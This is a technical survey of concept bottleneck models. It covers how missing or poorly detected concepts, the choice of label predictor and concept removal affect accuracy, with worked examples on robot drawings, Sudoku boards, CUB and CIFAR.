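Parisini and colleagues repeated the two-out-of-three task with a correlation of 0.25 between the three underlying numbers. The two remaining concepts then agree 58% of the time instead of 50%, which raises the best accuracy after removing the third from 75% to 79%. A label predictor trained on the true concepts scored 78.6%. They also used dSprites, a set of simple drawings of squares, ellipses and hearts. One concept, true for two of the three shapes, determines which two of the other four concepts decide the label. They removed the pair that decides the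 label for the third shape, so the best accuracy is $\tfrac23 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac14 = 0.75$, and the trained predictor reached 74.9%. In both cases, concept-only accuracy was a good estimate of *K*.

It was a poor estimate in another of their tests. They changed the two-out-of-three rule to $c_1 + c_2 + c_3 - c_1c_2 \ge 2$ to study labels that a linear predictor can't represent, and a linear predictor scored 68.7%. But the printed rule means "the third concept and at least one of the others", which a linear predictor can represent exactly as $c_1 + c_2 + 2c_3 \ge 3$. Either the experiment used a different rule or the predictor fell short of its best possible accuracy. Someone who saw only the 68.7% might have concluded that a concept was missing.

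In *ConceptShapes*, an artificial image dataset from *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024), a parameter $s$ controls how much information the concepts carry about the label. Accuracy rises with $s$ for every model tested. When $s$ is 0.5, the concepts don't help to predict the label at all, but models that also had a path around the concepts did no worse than an ordinary image network, which suggests that they learned to ignore the concepts.

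The linear label predictor also remains a standard choice. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) uses a linear predictor for the ordinary bottleneck model and a nonlinear one for the embedding model it is compared with. On a label like XOR, that difference alone could produce a gap of nearly 50 points between two models with the same complete set of concepts.

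## Complete concepts that are hard to detect: robots and Sudoku boards

In the XOR, Trigonometric and Dot tasks, the input determines every concept exactly, so detection errors contribute little to the accuracy gap. For *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński and colleagues built two artificial tasks in which the labelling rule is known but a model can fail to detect the concepts. The model sorts drawings of robots into two kinds in the first task and checks whether a completed Sudoku board is valid in the second. The main results are averages over ten training runs.

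### Robots with a known labelling rule

The robots come from a psychology experiment in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (Williams and Lombrozo, 2010). Participants saw eight robots of two kinds, called glorps and drents. Every robot had its own foot shape, but all the glorps had pointy feet and all the drents had flat ones. Of the 75 people who had to explain why each robot belonged to its kind, 26 found this rule. Of the 75 who had to describe the robots, only 6 found it, although this group mentioned feet more often. They tended to name particular shapes, such as triangular or L-shaped feet, rather than what the shapes had in common.

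In the 2026 version, each robot has seven features with two options each (head, body, ears, mouth, antennae, knees and elbows), one of six hand shapes and one of ten foot shapes. That makes $2^7 \times 6 \times 10 = 7{,}680$ robots. Five of the foot shapes are pointy and five are flat. The label depends on the score

$$s = 6n + 8\,[\text{pointy feet}] - 3\,[\text{knees}] - 2\,[\text{elbows}] - 16.5,$$

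where each bracket is 1 if the robot has the feature and 0 otherwise, and $n$ counts how many of five other features it has: a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears. The robot is a glorp with probability $1/(1+e^{-4.2s})$. For 8% of robots the score is only half a point from zero, and the label it favours occurs 89% of the time. For the rest, it occurs more than 99% of the time. A predictor that has every feature can therefore be right about 99% of the time.

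Skirzyński and colleagues compared two sets of concepts. The "oracle" set has seven concepts, including whether the feet are pointy. The "discovered" set simulates what annotators would write down from the training drawings, which contain only six of the ten foot shapes. It has 12 concepts because it replaces "pointy feet" with one concept for each of those six shapes, such as "flat square feet". The test drawings contain all ten foot shapes in equal numbers.

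Neither set includes elbows, so even the oracle set is incomplete. The best accuracy achievable from the true concepts, *K*, can be calculated from the labelling rule and is 93.0% for the oracle set. The discovered set is longer but less complete. Its *K* is 86.8%, because all six of its foot concepts are false for the 40% of test robots with other foot shapes.

### Splitting the gap

To measure how accurate a bottleneck model could be with better concept detection, the researchers replaced its predicted concepts with the true values. They did this only for robots whose predicted label had more than a 20% chance of changing, so the resulting accuracy approximates the concept-only accuracy *L*. The differences in the last three rows are in percentage points.

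| | Oracle set (7 concepts) | Discovered set (12 concepts) |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network (*D*) | 88% | 88% |
| Bottleneck model (*M*) | 84.5% | 77.6% |
| Bottleneck model with corrected concepts (*L*) | 92.0% | 85.7% |
| Accuracy gap (*D* − *M*) | 3.5 | 10.4 |
| Unconstrained network against corrected concepts (*D* − *L*) | −4.0 | 2.3 |
| Cost of predicted concepts (*L* − *M*) | 7.5 | 8.1 |

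With the oracle set, the bottleneck model would be 4 points more accurate than the unconstrained network if it had the right concept values. Detection errors lower its accuracy by 7.5 points, leaving it 3.5 points behind. With the discovered set, it is less accurate than the unconstrained network even when the concept values are correct.

The gap is 6.9 points wider for the discovered set, and 6.3 of those points come from *D* − *L*. Incompleteness accounts for nearly all of that, since *K* falls by 6.2 points between the two sets. Within each set, though, detection errors make up the larger part of the gap. Completeness alone would therefore have predicted the growth in the gap fairly well, but not its size.

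The label predictor itself loses little accuracy, with *L* within about a point of *K* for both sets. This is unsurprising, since the score is a weighted sum and the label predictor is linear.

### Knees that are hard to make out

Most of the detection loss with the oracle set seems to come from one concept, whether a robot has knees. The drawings are only 32 pixels square, and the detector does no better than chance on knees. If it detected the other six concepts perfectly and its output for knees carried no information, a label predictor that relied on all seven concepts would be right 84.4% of the time under the labelling rule, which is almost exactly the bottleneck model's accuracy.

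A label predictor that ignored knees could reach 91.3% in the same situation. The one in this experiment didn't learn to ignore them because it was trained independently, on the true concept values, where knees are informative. Sequential training might have avoided much of the loss.

Skirzyński and colleagues tested something close to this by forbidding a negative weight on knees, which set the weight to zero because its true value is negative. The model became significantly more accurate with predicted concepts, for both concept sets. But correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 without the restriction, and the unrestricted model was more accurate with corrected concepts. Whether a concept is worth using therefore depends on whether the model will have its true value.

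Average concept accuracy can hide such a problem. The researchers compared a simulated expert, who was right 80% of the time on every concept, with a language model that was also right about 80% of the time overall but only 50% of the time on knees. When each could correct one concept per robot in the oracle set, the expert raised accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6%, while the language model lowered it to 83.9%. Swapping only their answers about knees changed accuracy to 84.0% with the expert and 88.5% with the language model.

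The low resolution also complicates the comparison with the unconstrained network. If nobody could see knees or elbows at 32 pixels, the best accuracy from the image, *B*, would be 91.3% rather than 99%. Part of the 4-point advantage from corrected concepts would then be unattainable for any model that sees only the image, as with CUB's class-level lists.

A second labelling rule gives a clearer example of a complete set of concepts that the model detects poorly. Under this rule, a robot is a drent only if it has an open mouth, flat feet and knees, which is true of one robot in eight. The oracle set includes all three concepts, so it determines the label almost perfectly. Yet the bottleneck model reached only 83.9% accuracy, less than the 87.5% it would have scored by labelling every robot a glorp. With corrected concepts, it reached 97.3%.

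### Foot shapes outside the list

The discovered set fails mainly on robots with foot shapes it omits. With corrected concepts, the model was right on 77% of these robots and 92% of the others. With the oracle set, the figures were 91% and 93%.

A robot without knees that has two of the five features counted by $n$ is almost certainly a glorp if its feet are pointy and a drent if they are flat. If its foot shape is not on the list, all six foot concepts are correctly false in both cases, so a person who checks them will find nothing to correct. The rule implies that the best possible accuracy on such robots is about 77%. The model reached this accuracy, so a better label predictor would not have helped.

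The concept "pointy feet" would have covered the new foot shapes. If the test robots had only had the six familiar foot shapes, the annotators' list would have been complete except for elbows. A list that is complete on the training data may therefore not be complete on new data, even when the labelling rule stays the same.

### Three architectures with more information

A model that passes on more than the concept values might recover the missing foot shapes from the image. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three such models: the concept embedding model, a probabilistic model and an energy-based model. The probabilistic model represents each concept by a distribution over vectors. The energy-based model uses one encoding of the image both to detect concepts and to predict the label. It predicts the label from the image until someone corrects a concept, and from the concepts afterwards. Accuracies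 are in per cent, and the unconstrained network's 88% is the baseline.

| Model | Oracle set | Oracle set, corrected | Discovered set | Discovered set, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 84.5 | 92.0 | 77.6 | 85.7 |
| Concept embedding | 84.2 | 89.2 | 85.8 | 87.6 |
| Probabilistic | 86.8 | 90.2 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| Energy-based | 87.3 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 84.3 |

All four models beat the unconstrained network after correction with the oracle set, but none did with the discovered set. Without corrections, using the less complete set lowered the energy-based model's score by 13 points and the probabilistic model's by less than one. The embedding model scored slightly higher with it, but the difference was within the variation between runs.

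The researchers traced each model's failure on the discovered set to a different cause. For the embedding model, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a network's internal values, to tell from the six foot vectors whether a robot's feet were pointy. Probes trained and tested on robots with unlisted foot shapes were at least 99% accurate in each of four training runs. The accuracy of probes trained on the familiar shapes and tested on the unlisted ones ranged from 30% to 90%. The vectors therefore contain the information, but in a form that a label predictor trained on familiar shapes often can't use.

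The 99% result doesn't show that the vectors represent pointiness itself. Only four foot shapes are unlisted, and all four appeared in both the training and the test data for that probe, so it could have learned to recognise each shape separately.

When a person corrects a concept, the probabilistic model replaces the vector it computed from the image with a fixed vector for "present" or "absent". Training shapes these fixed vectors to match the detector, so if the detector can't recognise a concept, the two vectors end up nearly identical. Correcting "knees" then removes information from the image and adds almost none. Under the rule with few drents, this model classified every robot as a glorp, and correcting one concept per robot left its accuracy at 87.5%.

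Learning the concepts lowered the energy-based model's accuracy. When the researchers retrained it in four runs without the concept terms in its training objective, accuracy rose by about 8 points on average, with gains on both familiar and unlisted foot shapes. Koh and colleagues had found the opposite on CUB, where their most accurate network learned concepts as an extra task. The concept list may explain the difference, since the energy-based model did well with the oracle set.

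### Twenty-seven conditions on a Sudoku board

The Sudoku task has a fully complete concept set. Its 27 concepts are whether each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine 3-by-3 blocks contains every digit once. A finished board is valid exactly when all 27 are true, so *K* is 100%. A linear label predictor can represent this rule by checking whether the concept values add up to 27.

The difficulty is that one wrong concept is enough to make a valid board look invalid. If the detector gets each concept wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error on a board is

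$$1 - (1-e)^{27}.$$

If the detector has an error rate of 1% per concept, it would misclassify about 24% of valid boards. To keep that figure below 1%, it would have to be right on 99.96% of concepts. Invalid boards are much less likely to be misclassified because those in this benchmark violate at least two conditions. At a 1% error rate, fewer than one in 10,000 would pass as valid.

The same problem arose in an earlier Sudoku task, where a network had to solve a puzzle from pictures of its digits. *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023) describes a digit reader that was 99.2% accurate. A puzzle had 36.2 given digits on average, so the chance of reading all of them correctly was $0.992^{36.2}$, or about 75%.

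Skirzyński and colleagues generated 1,000 boards, half of them valid, and used 600 for training. They drew each board with a mixture of printed and handwritten digits, at either 50 or 10 pixels per cell. A separate network recognized the digits, and the detector derived the 27 concepts from them. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the measured accuracies.

| | 50 pixels per cell | 10 pixels per cell |
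|---|---|---|
| Digits read correctly | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| Concepts detected correctly | 97.5% | 92.3% |
| Boards with at least one wrong concept | 25% | 59% |
| Expected if concept errors were independent | 50% | 89% |
| Expected if digit errors were independent | 22% | 59% |

The formula for independent concept errors overestimates the loss because one misread digit can change three concepts at once, those for its row, column and block. Assuming instead that errors in the 81 digits are independent fits the measurements much better. The loss is still large in both cases. A fall of less than one percentage point in digit accuracy more than doubled the share of boards with a wrong concept.

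### How many boards the models could check

A model could leave a board to a person when its prediction was uncertain, but it had to be 99% accurate on the boards it labeled. Its coverage is the share of boards it labeled. For the columns marked "verified", a person could check as many concepts as needed on the boards the model had left unlabeled.

| Model | 50 pixels | 50 pixels, verified | 10 pixels | 10 pixels, verified |
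|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | 2.6% | – | 4.3% | – |
| Standard bottleneck | 79.8% | 88.5% | 58.8% | 88.5% |
| Concept embedding | 72.5% | 89.5% | 36.4% | 64.7% |
| Probabilistic | 79.5% | 92.9% | 39.6% | 66.3% |
| Energy-based | 53.1% | 69.3% | 34.5% | 58.5% |

Lower resolution reduced the coverage of every concept-based model by 19 to 40 points, even though the concept set remained complete. Some of these figures vary a lot between runs, and the energy-based model's drop was not statistically significant. The size of the drop also depends on the required accuracy. At a 90% target, the standard bottleneck model's coverage fell by only 5 points, from 99.4% to 94.5%.

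The true concepts determine whether a board is valid, but verification did not bring coverage to 100% because the label predictor had learned a lenient version of the rule. The standard model's label predictor gave boards with three violated conditions an average 77% probability of being valid. This leniency can be useful when the concepts are predicted, because one misread digit on a valid board also produces about three apparent violations. But it makes the model's predictions uncertain for boards that actually violate only a few conditions. At 50 pixels, 42% of the boards that the standard model had left to a person would still have been left to a person if every concept had been verified.

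A researcher who knows the rule can write it into the label predictor instead of training one. In a separate test, the researchers flipped 30% of the training labels. A bottleneck model with the rule built in was unaffected, one with a learned label predictor lost about 5 points of accuracy, and the unconstrained network lost about 20. However, a strict rule can reduce accuracy when concepts are unreliable. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* found that, on CUB and CIFAR-10, linear label predictors became more accurate as the number of concepts grew, while those built from AND rules became less accurate because a single wrong concept can make an AND rule fail.

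### Why the unconstrained network did so badly

On Sudoku, the bottleneck models were far ahead of the unconstrained network, although detection errors on a complete concept set would normally be expected to leave them behind. Skirzyński and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck models benefit from dividing the problem into recognising each condition and learning how the conditions combine. The unconstrained network has to learn the whole rule from 600 labels of "valid" or "invalid", and its confidence is rarely high enough for it to label a board. In terms of the identity, the unconstrained network's shortfall from the best possible accuracy is much larger than the bottleneck model's detection loss.

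Other networks have had similar trouble with Sudoku. *NeuPSL* (2022) trained convolutional networks to judge small boards of sixteen cells, and they failed to generalise even when given the correct digits. *A-NeSI* (2022) compared methods on full-size boards, and only its own did better than random guessing. Chang and colleagues found that SATNet, a network layer that learns logical rules from examples, solved no Sudoku puzzles from pictures when trained without labels for the individual digits. Its earlier apparent success had relied on those labels, which had been included in its training by accident.

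The 2026 comparison reflects differences in architecture as well as the contribution of concept labels. The bottleneck models' detectors are designed to combine the digits within each row, column and block, whereas the unconstrained network uses ordinary convolutional layers and has to learn these groups. It might have done considerably better with the groups built in. The 77-point difference at the higher resolution is in coverage at 99% accuracy, a much stricter measure than accuracy on all boards, so it shouldn't be interpreted as a difference in overall accuracy.

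Skirzyński and colleagues intend the benchmarks to diagnose models, not to rank them. They expect findings to carry over to real tasks that work the same way, such as checking documents that are valid only if many conditions hold at once. They warn that performance may be lower on real data than on these simplified tasks.

They also replaced predicted concepts with their true values on two sets of real photographs. On Derm7pt, a collection of skin images with seven concepts annotated by clinicians, this raised a bottleneck model's accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. On 25 CUB species with the original per-image annotations, accuracy rose from 39.6% to 70.6%, a result from a single training run. Predicting the concepts lost more accuracy on both sets than the 7.5 points lost on the robots, but neither concept set is known to be complete, and the annotators may have recorded things that the photographs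 barely show.

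## What happened when researchers removed concepts

With real photographs, researchers study missing concepts by shortening a long list of concepts and measuring how much accuracy the model loses. A removal curve plots task accuracy against the number of concepts left. On CUB, cutting the list to a fifth lowered the accuracy of one kind of bottleneck model by more than 20 points. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in a hundred classes, cutting it to a quarter lowered another model's accuracy by about 3 points. Completeness explains only part of this difference, because the researchers removed different things in different ways.

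### Deleting, hiding and estimating

The most direct way to remove a concept is to delete its annotations and retrain the model. The new label predictor can then give more weight to the remaining concepts. It takes less computation to replace the concept's value in a trained model with a constant, such as its average, but the label predictor then keeps its old weights.

Suppose the label is the sum of two concept values, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. A linear label predictor gives each a weight of 1. If a researcher hides the second concept from the trained predictor, the prediction is the first concept's value and the mean squared error is 1. If the researcher instead retrains the predictor without the second concept, the weight on the first rises to 1.8, because the first concept partly predicts the second, and the error is only 0.36. Retraining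 is the relevant test for completeness because it measures how much the concept adds to the rest of the list, while hiding measures how much one trained model relies on it.

Retraining a large network for every possible list is slow. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate the retrained parameters from the existing ones. In one common form, the estimate is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} \approx \theta - H^{-1} g,$$

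where $\theta$ stands for the current parameters, $g$ is the slope at those parameters of the training loss without the concept, and $H$ describes how that loss curves. In the example, the slope is −1.6 and the curvature is 2, so the estimated weight is $1 + 0.8 = 1.8$, exactly the retrained value. The estimate is exact there because the squared error of a linear predictor is a quadratic function of its weights. For a neural network it is only an approximation, and it usually gets worse the more a researcher removes.

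*Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) derives estimates of this kind for removing concepts, correcting concept labels, and removing or adding training examples, so that people can edit a model without retraining it. These estimates are suitable for dropping one faulty concept. Retraining is safer for a cut from 112 concepts to 22, and researchers retrained the model in all the experiments below that shorten a concept list.

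### Single concepts and whole groups

Removing concepts from CUB's list one at a time can have a very different effect from removing them a group at a time. Suppose birds come in four equally common wing colours and every bird has exactly one, so the "wing colour" group carries 2 bits of information. Deleting "black wing" loses nothing, since a bird with none of the other three colours must have black wings. Deleting a second colour loses 0.5 bits, a third loses 0.69 and the last loses 0.81. Deleting the whole group at once loses all 2 bits.

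In CUB, however, the majority vote and the dropping of rare attributes can leave a species with no value in a group, so a blank doesn't always imply a particular colour. Even so, deleting scattered single concepts should reduce accuracy less than deleting the same number of concepts in whole groups.

Keeping a random quarter of the individual concepts also covers more groups than keeping a random quarter of the groups. If each of the 28 groups had four concepts, the first method would keep at least one concept from about 19 groups, while the second would keep concepts from only 7. The first gives the model some information about most parts of the bird, while the second may leave out every concept that describes the wings.

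### Shorter lists on CUB

In 2022, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues removed individual concepts. For each point on their curve, they drew five random subsets of the 112 concepts, trained every model from scratch on each subset and averaged the results. Having fewer concepts reduced the accuracy of hard and soft bottleneck models but had only a mild effect on the concept embedding model and on the hybrid, which has unsupervised units alongside its concept values.

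With 28 concepts, a quarter of the full list, the hybrid reached 77.2% accuracy and the embedding model 76.8%. With the full list, the hybrid had reached 70.7% and the embedding model 77.1%, compared with 73.4% for the unconstrained network. The hybrid's apparent gain is doubtful because the 95% confidence interval for its full-list accuracy runs from 64.3% to 77.7%. But neither model showed any sign of an accuracy gap with three quarters of its annotations removed.

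Shortening the list also made these models smaller. Both pass on 16 numbers per concept, so the layer before the label predictor shrank from 1,792 numbers to 448, which is probably still ample. When the researchers kept the short list and cut each concept's vector to two numbers, the embedding model fell behind an unconstrained network of the same size, though by less than 1.5 points. A removal curve for such models can therefore combine the effects of fewer annotations and a narrower layer.

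The researchers then tried to recover the 84 deleted concepts from the models trained on the other 28. Linear probes were right 94.3% of the time for the embedding model and 91.8% for the hybrid. These figures somewhat overstate how much the models retained, because many CUB concepts are rare and a probe can often be right by predicting "absent". A network that recognises the species could also infer the deleted concepts from that alone. Even so, the models clearly still contained information about the deleted concepts.

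Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) varied the number of CUB concepts used by soft bottleneck models trained in different ways. Independently trained models lost the most accuracy when concepts were removed, because their label predictors train on the true annotations and never learn to use any other information in the predicted concept values. How quickly accuracy falls as concepts are removed therefore depends on the training method as well as on the concepts.

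Most of the experiments in the 2026 paper use a fixed list of 22 concepts, which Espinosa Zarlenga calls CUB-Incomplete. These concepts make up 7 of the 28 groups, chosen at random. With this list, an independent bottleneck model classified 47.6% of the test photographs correctly, and a hybrid with 500 unsupervised units classified 73.3%.

The two models detected the 22 concepts about equally well, each ranking a photograph with a given concept above one without it about 94% of the time. Better concept detection therefore can't explain the 25.7-point difference, most of which must come from information that reaches the label predictor through the extra units. The extra units weren't the only difference between the models, though, because the hybrid's training also penalised errors it made when given the true concept values.

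### Splitting the loss on the short list

Marcou and colleagues' hard bottleneck model did about as well with 22 concepts as the independent model on CUB-Incomplete. The table below compares their results for the full and short concept lists to show where accuracy was lost. The first three rows are accuracies in per cent, and the last two are in percentage points.

| | 112 concepts | 22 concepts | Change |
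|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | 68.6 | 64.8 | −3.8 |
| Linear classifier on true concepts | 100 | 84.9 | −15.1 |
| Hard bottleneck model | 69.6 | 47.9 | −21.7 |
| Cost of predicted concepts | 30.4 | 37.0 | +6.6 |
| Accuracy gap | −1.0 | 16.9 | +17.9 |

The bottleneck model lost 21.7 points. Concept-only accuracy fell by 15.1 points, and the other 6.6 came from a larger loss of accuracy when using predicted concepts. The larger loss is likely because a long list contains overlapping concepts, so the label predictor can use correct values for belly and underparts to make up for a mistake about breast colour. With 22 concepts, fewer others are left to correct a mistake. Removing concepts can therefore lower accuracy both by taking away information and by making the remaining errors more harmful.

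Concept-only accuracy would have been a poor predictor of the 17-point gap, because the class-level lists kept it well above the unconstrained network's accuracy. It was more useful on the shortened AwA2 list, where it predicted a gap of 16 points and the actual gap was 24.

Removing concepts also changed how much a person could improve accuracy by correcting the remaining ones. With all 112 concepts, every model that Espinosa Zarlenga tested became more accurate as a simulated expert corrected its values, although some improved only slightly. With 22 concepts, several stopped improving, including large hybrids trained without the extra penalty and embedding models trained without corrected values. Two models can therefore have similar removal curves but differ greatly in how much they benefit from corrections to their remaining concepts.

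### A curve that is nearly flat

In *CI-CBM*, Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues (2026) built a bottleneck model for class-incremental learning, where new classes arrive in phases and the model can't keep images from earlier phases. They randomly masked part of the concept list and trained the model on the rest. The figures are percentage accuracies averaged over the phases.

| Concepts kept | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
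|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68.8 | 48.6 |
| 75% | 68.4 | 48.0 |
| 50% | 67.5 | 47.5 |
| 25% | 65.5 | 46.5 |

The language model GPT-3 wrote these concepts in response to three requests about each class: its most important features, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. The researchers removed phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases too similar to a class name, and near-duplicates. Instead of human annotators, SigLIP, a network trained on images and text, scored how well each phrase matched each training image. The concept layer then learned to reproduce the pattern of those scores.

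The result was 872 concepts for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, so a quarter of the list is still 218 concepts, or about two per class. By comparison, CUB-Incomplete has 22 concepts for 200 species. The final layer was also sparse, and with the full list each class had non-zero weights on only about 5% of the concepts, or roughly 42. Even the shortest list was five times that long, which left plenty of substitutes for the removed ones.

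Tree swallows in CUB show how the substitution works. With the full list of concepts, the model recognised them partly by "blue head" and "small, forked tail". When the researchers masked half the list, including these two, the model put weight on "blue eyes" and "small, rounded body" instead. Tree swallows have dark eyes, so the "blue eyes" value was probably responding to their blue plumage, which is useful for identifying them but isn't what the label describes.

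The flatness also has a mathematical explanation. Each concept value is a weighted sum of the 512 features produced by ResNet-18, a standard image network, so the values contain at most 512 independent numbers, however many concepts are on the list. Three quarters of the CIFAR-100 list is 654 concepts, which could still preserve everything in those features. Each value is also continuous, so it can carry much more information than a yes or no.

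It is therefore unclear how much the accuracy depends on the concepts' meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues got high accuracy from random, meaningless concepts once they had enough of them. A useful control would replace the 218 remaining concepts with 218 random weighted sums of the same features. If accuracy stayed near 65.5%, the image network would explain the flat curve, rather than the list of concepts. Another test by Javadi and colleagues gives some support to this explanation. They added noise as strong as the signal to the SigLIP scores, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell only from 68.8% to 67.9%.

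In another test, however, replacing GPT-3's concepts with concepts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, lowered accuracy on CUB over twenty phases from 66.1% to 23.8%. The same change lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by less than 2 points. ConceptNet presumably contains little about the differences between bird species. The model can compensate for missing concepts, but only if enough relevant ones remain.

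A flat curve shows only that the short list works about as well as the full one, not that the full list was complete. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-100, with a stronger image network and the full list, the bottleneck model reached 85.6% accuracy, while the best method without a bottleneck reached 92.8%. Espinosa Zarlenga takes such gaps as a sign that automatically written lists lack information about the label. That may be right, but poor concept detection or a restricted label predictor could also cause a gap.

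### Removing the most informative concepts first

In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of removing half the concepts. They removed a random half, which gives a typical short list. To create a harder case, they estimated how much information each concept group carries about the label and removed the most informative groups first.

The researchers measured leakage on the halved concept lists, not task accuracy. Their main score compares how well the other concepts can be inferred from one concept's predicted value and from its true value. The score is 0 when both values are equally informative and rises as the difference grows. The table gives the scores on CUB, multiplied by 100.

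| Model | Full list | Random half removed | Most informative half removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, independent | 3.8 | 12.3 | 14.3 |
| Hard, joint | 4.3 | 13.1 | 15.7 |
| Soft, joint | 4.7 | 13.0 | 16.3 |

Removing a random half roughly tripled the score, and removing the most informative half raised it by another two or three points. The order of removal made less difference on AwA2, where the soft model scored 10.7 after random removal and 11.2 after informed removal, a difference well within the variation between runs. The paper's main proposal, a training penalty on the information that concept values carry about the image, lowered the soft model's CUB scores to about 11 and 13.

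Models may leak more when the list lacks concepts the label predictor needs, but this can't fully explain the higher score. The score also tripled for the independent model, whose detector trains without labels and so isn't trained to make up for missing concepts. The score may partly reflect how a detector changes when it has fewer concepts to learn.

Galliamov and colleagues scored each group separately, so their ranking ignores redundancy and synergy between groups. The half they removed may therefore not be the half whose loss would reduce accuracy most.

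The researchers measured accuracy in a related test, replacing some of CUB's 112 concepts with random noise while keeping the list the same length. For the soft joint model, the table gives task accuracy averaged over an increasing number of corrected concept groups.

| Concepts replaced by noise | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (%) | 54.4 | 53.1 | 51.3 | 50.7 | 46.1 | 32.1 |

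The first 16 replacements lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, or about 0.2 per concept. The last 32 lowered it by 14 points, or more than 0.4 per concept. We would expect this pattern from an overlapping list, because the remaining concepts can substitute for those lost early but not for those lost later. But replacing a concept with noise differs from deleting it, since the label predictor still receives the useless values and has to learn to ignore them.

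### When a longer list does worse

Removing concepts would make some models more accurate. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, for example, label predictors built from AND rules became less accurate as concepts were added.

Detection errors add up, as they did on the Sudoku boards. If a detector is right about each concept 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get every concept right 77% of the time for a rule that needs five concepts, but 36% of the time for a rule that needs twenty. A weighted sum is less sensitive to these errors because one wrong value shifts the total only slightly.

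The linear label predictors in the same experiments improved with the longer list, so the added concepts carried information about the label. The AND rules' failure to improve therefore shows a limit of that type of label predictor.

### Making removal curves comparable

The main experiments differ in almost every choice that affects the shape of the curve.

| Experiment | Shortest list described above | What the researchers removed | How they chose it | What they measured |
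|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues | 28 of 112 | Single concepts | At random | Task and concept accuracy |
| Espinosa Zarlenga | 22 of 112 | Whole groups | At random, one fixed subset | Task accuracy, with and without corrections |
| Javadi and colleagues | 25% | Single concepts | At random | Accuracy averaged over phases |
| Galliamov and colleagues | Half | Whole groups in the informed test | At random, or most informative first | Leakage |

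A removal curve is hard to interpret unless the researchers report the order in which they removed concepts, whether they removed them singly or in groups, and whether they retrained both parts of the model, only the label predictor, or neither. If the model has extra units, they should also report the size of the layer.

Repeated runs should vary the subset of concepts as well as the random starting point of training. The independent model's 47.6% on CUB-Incomplete has a margin of about one percentage point, but all the runs used the same seven concept groups, so the margin covers only variation in training. Each point on the 2022 curve is based on five subsets, which is better, although five is a small sample of the possible subsets.

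Each point also needs to be compared with an unconstrained network trained the same way, because accuracy on CUB varies widely between papers. The unconstrained network scored 68.6% in the experiments of Marcou and colleagues, 73.4% in the 2022 paper and 91.9% in the paper by Galliamov and colleagues. Training time alone can affect accuracy more than removing a large share of the concepts. With all 112 concepts, the soft joint model in the paper by Galliamov and colleagues scored 70.8% after 100 passes through the training data and 79.5% after 1,000.

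Measuring concept-only accuracy at each point would help explain a flat curve. If concept-only accuracy stays high as the list shrinks, the remaining concepts may contain the information the model needs. If it falls while the full model's accuracy doesn't, the model is getting that information some other way. On CUB, this check works better with the original per-image annotations than with the class-level lists. Concepts written by a language model have no true annotations, but researchers could round the image–text scores to yes or no and train a label predictor on those.

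None of these experiments removed the least useful concepts first, although someone trying to save on annotation would. Random removal shows the accuracy of an average list of a given length, so a carefully chosen list of 22 concepts might do much better than 47.6%.

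## Accuracy beyond what the annotated concepts carry

A concept-based model can be more accurate than a predictor given the correct value of every annotated concept. On the Trigonometric task, the soft bottleneck model reached 98.4% accuracy, although the true concepts allow only 75%. Such a model uses information about the label that the annotations lack.

### How extra information reaches the label predictor

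Soft values, concept vectors and side channels can all carry this extra information. Joint training tends to increase it, because it also adjusts the detector to reduce the label error. This can strengthen any variation in a concept value that helps to predict the label, even if that variation is unrelated to the concept. Even hard values can carry extra information, since a detector trained on CUB's class-level labels can recognise the species first and then output the concepts annotated for that species.

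Espinosa Zarlenga gives a formal definition of this kind of leakage, called task leakage. Let $\hat{C}_i$ be whatever the model passes on for concept $i$, whether a number or a vector, and let $C_i$ be the true annotation. The concept has task leakage when

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

so that the model's version of the concept carries more information about the label than the annotation does. Inter-concept leakage is the same inequality with another concept $C_j$ in place of the label.

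The definition applies to one concept at a time. If the value for "black wing" also reveals the colour of the belly, it has task leakage, even if belly colour is already an annotated concept and the label predictor gains no new information. The relevant quantity for the accuracy gap is $I(Y;\hat{C}\mid C)$, the information about the label that all the model's concept representations together add to the true annotations. It can't exceed $I(Y;X\mid C)$, so it is zero when the concept set is complete.

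Noisy annotations can also satisfy the inequality. Suppose that one of two equally common species always has black wings, the other never does, and annotators get the wing colour wrong in one in five photographs. The annotation carries 0.28 bits about the species. A detector that identifies wing colour perfectly carries 1 bit, so it leaks by the definition, even though its output is exactly the concept the annotators were trying to record.

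### One list of names, two sets of labels

CUB has two sets of labels for the same 112 concept names, and Saralajew and colleagues compared them in an October 2026 audit. The class-level labels identify the species exactly. The researchers also trained a logistic regression, a small neural network and a set of decision trees to predict the species from the original per-image labels. The neural network did best and was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

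Completeness therefore depends on the annotations as well as on the list of concept names. CUB's list is complete when every photograph of a species gets that species' typical values, but it appears far from complete when each photograph gets one crowdworker's answers about it.

The researchers also trained a joint bottleneck model and a concept embedding model on each set of labels. With per-image labels, the bottleneck model reached 58.2% and the embedding model 67.5%, which is 21 and 30 points above the accuracy achievable from the true annotations. With class-level labels, they reached 72.6% and 76.9%, both more than 20 points below the accuracy achievable from the true annotations. In the identity for the accuracy gap, the accuracy lost by using predicted concepts (*L* − *M*) is therefore negative for per-image labels and positive for class-level labels.

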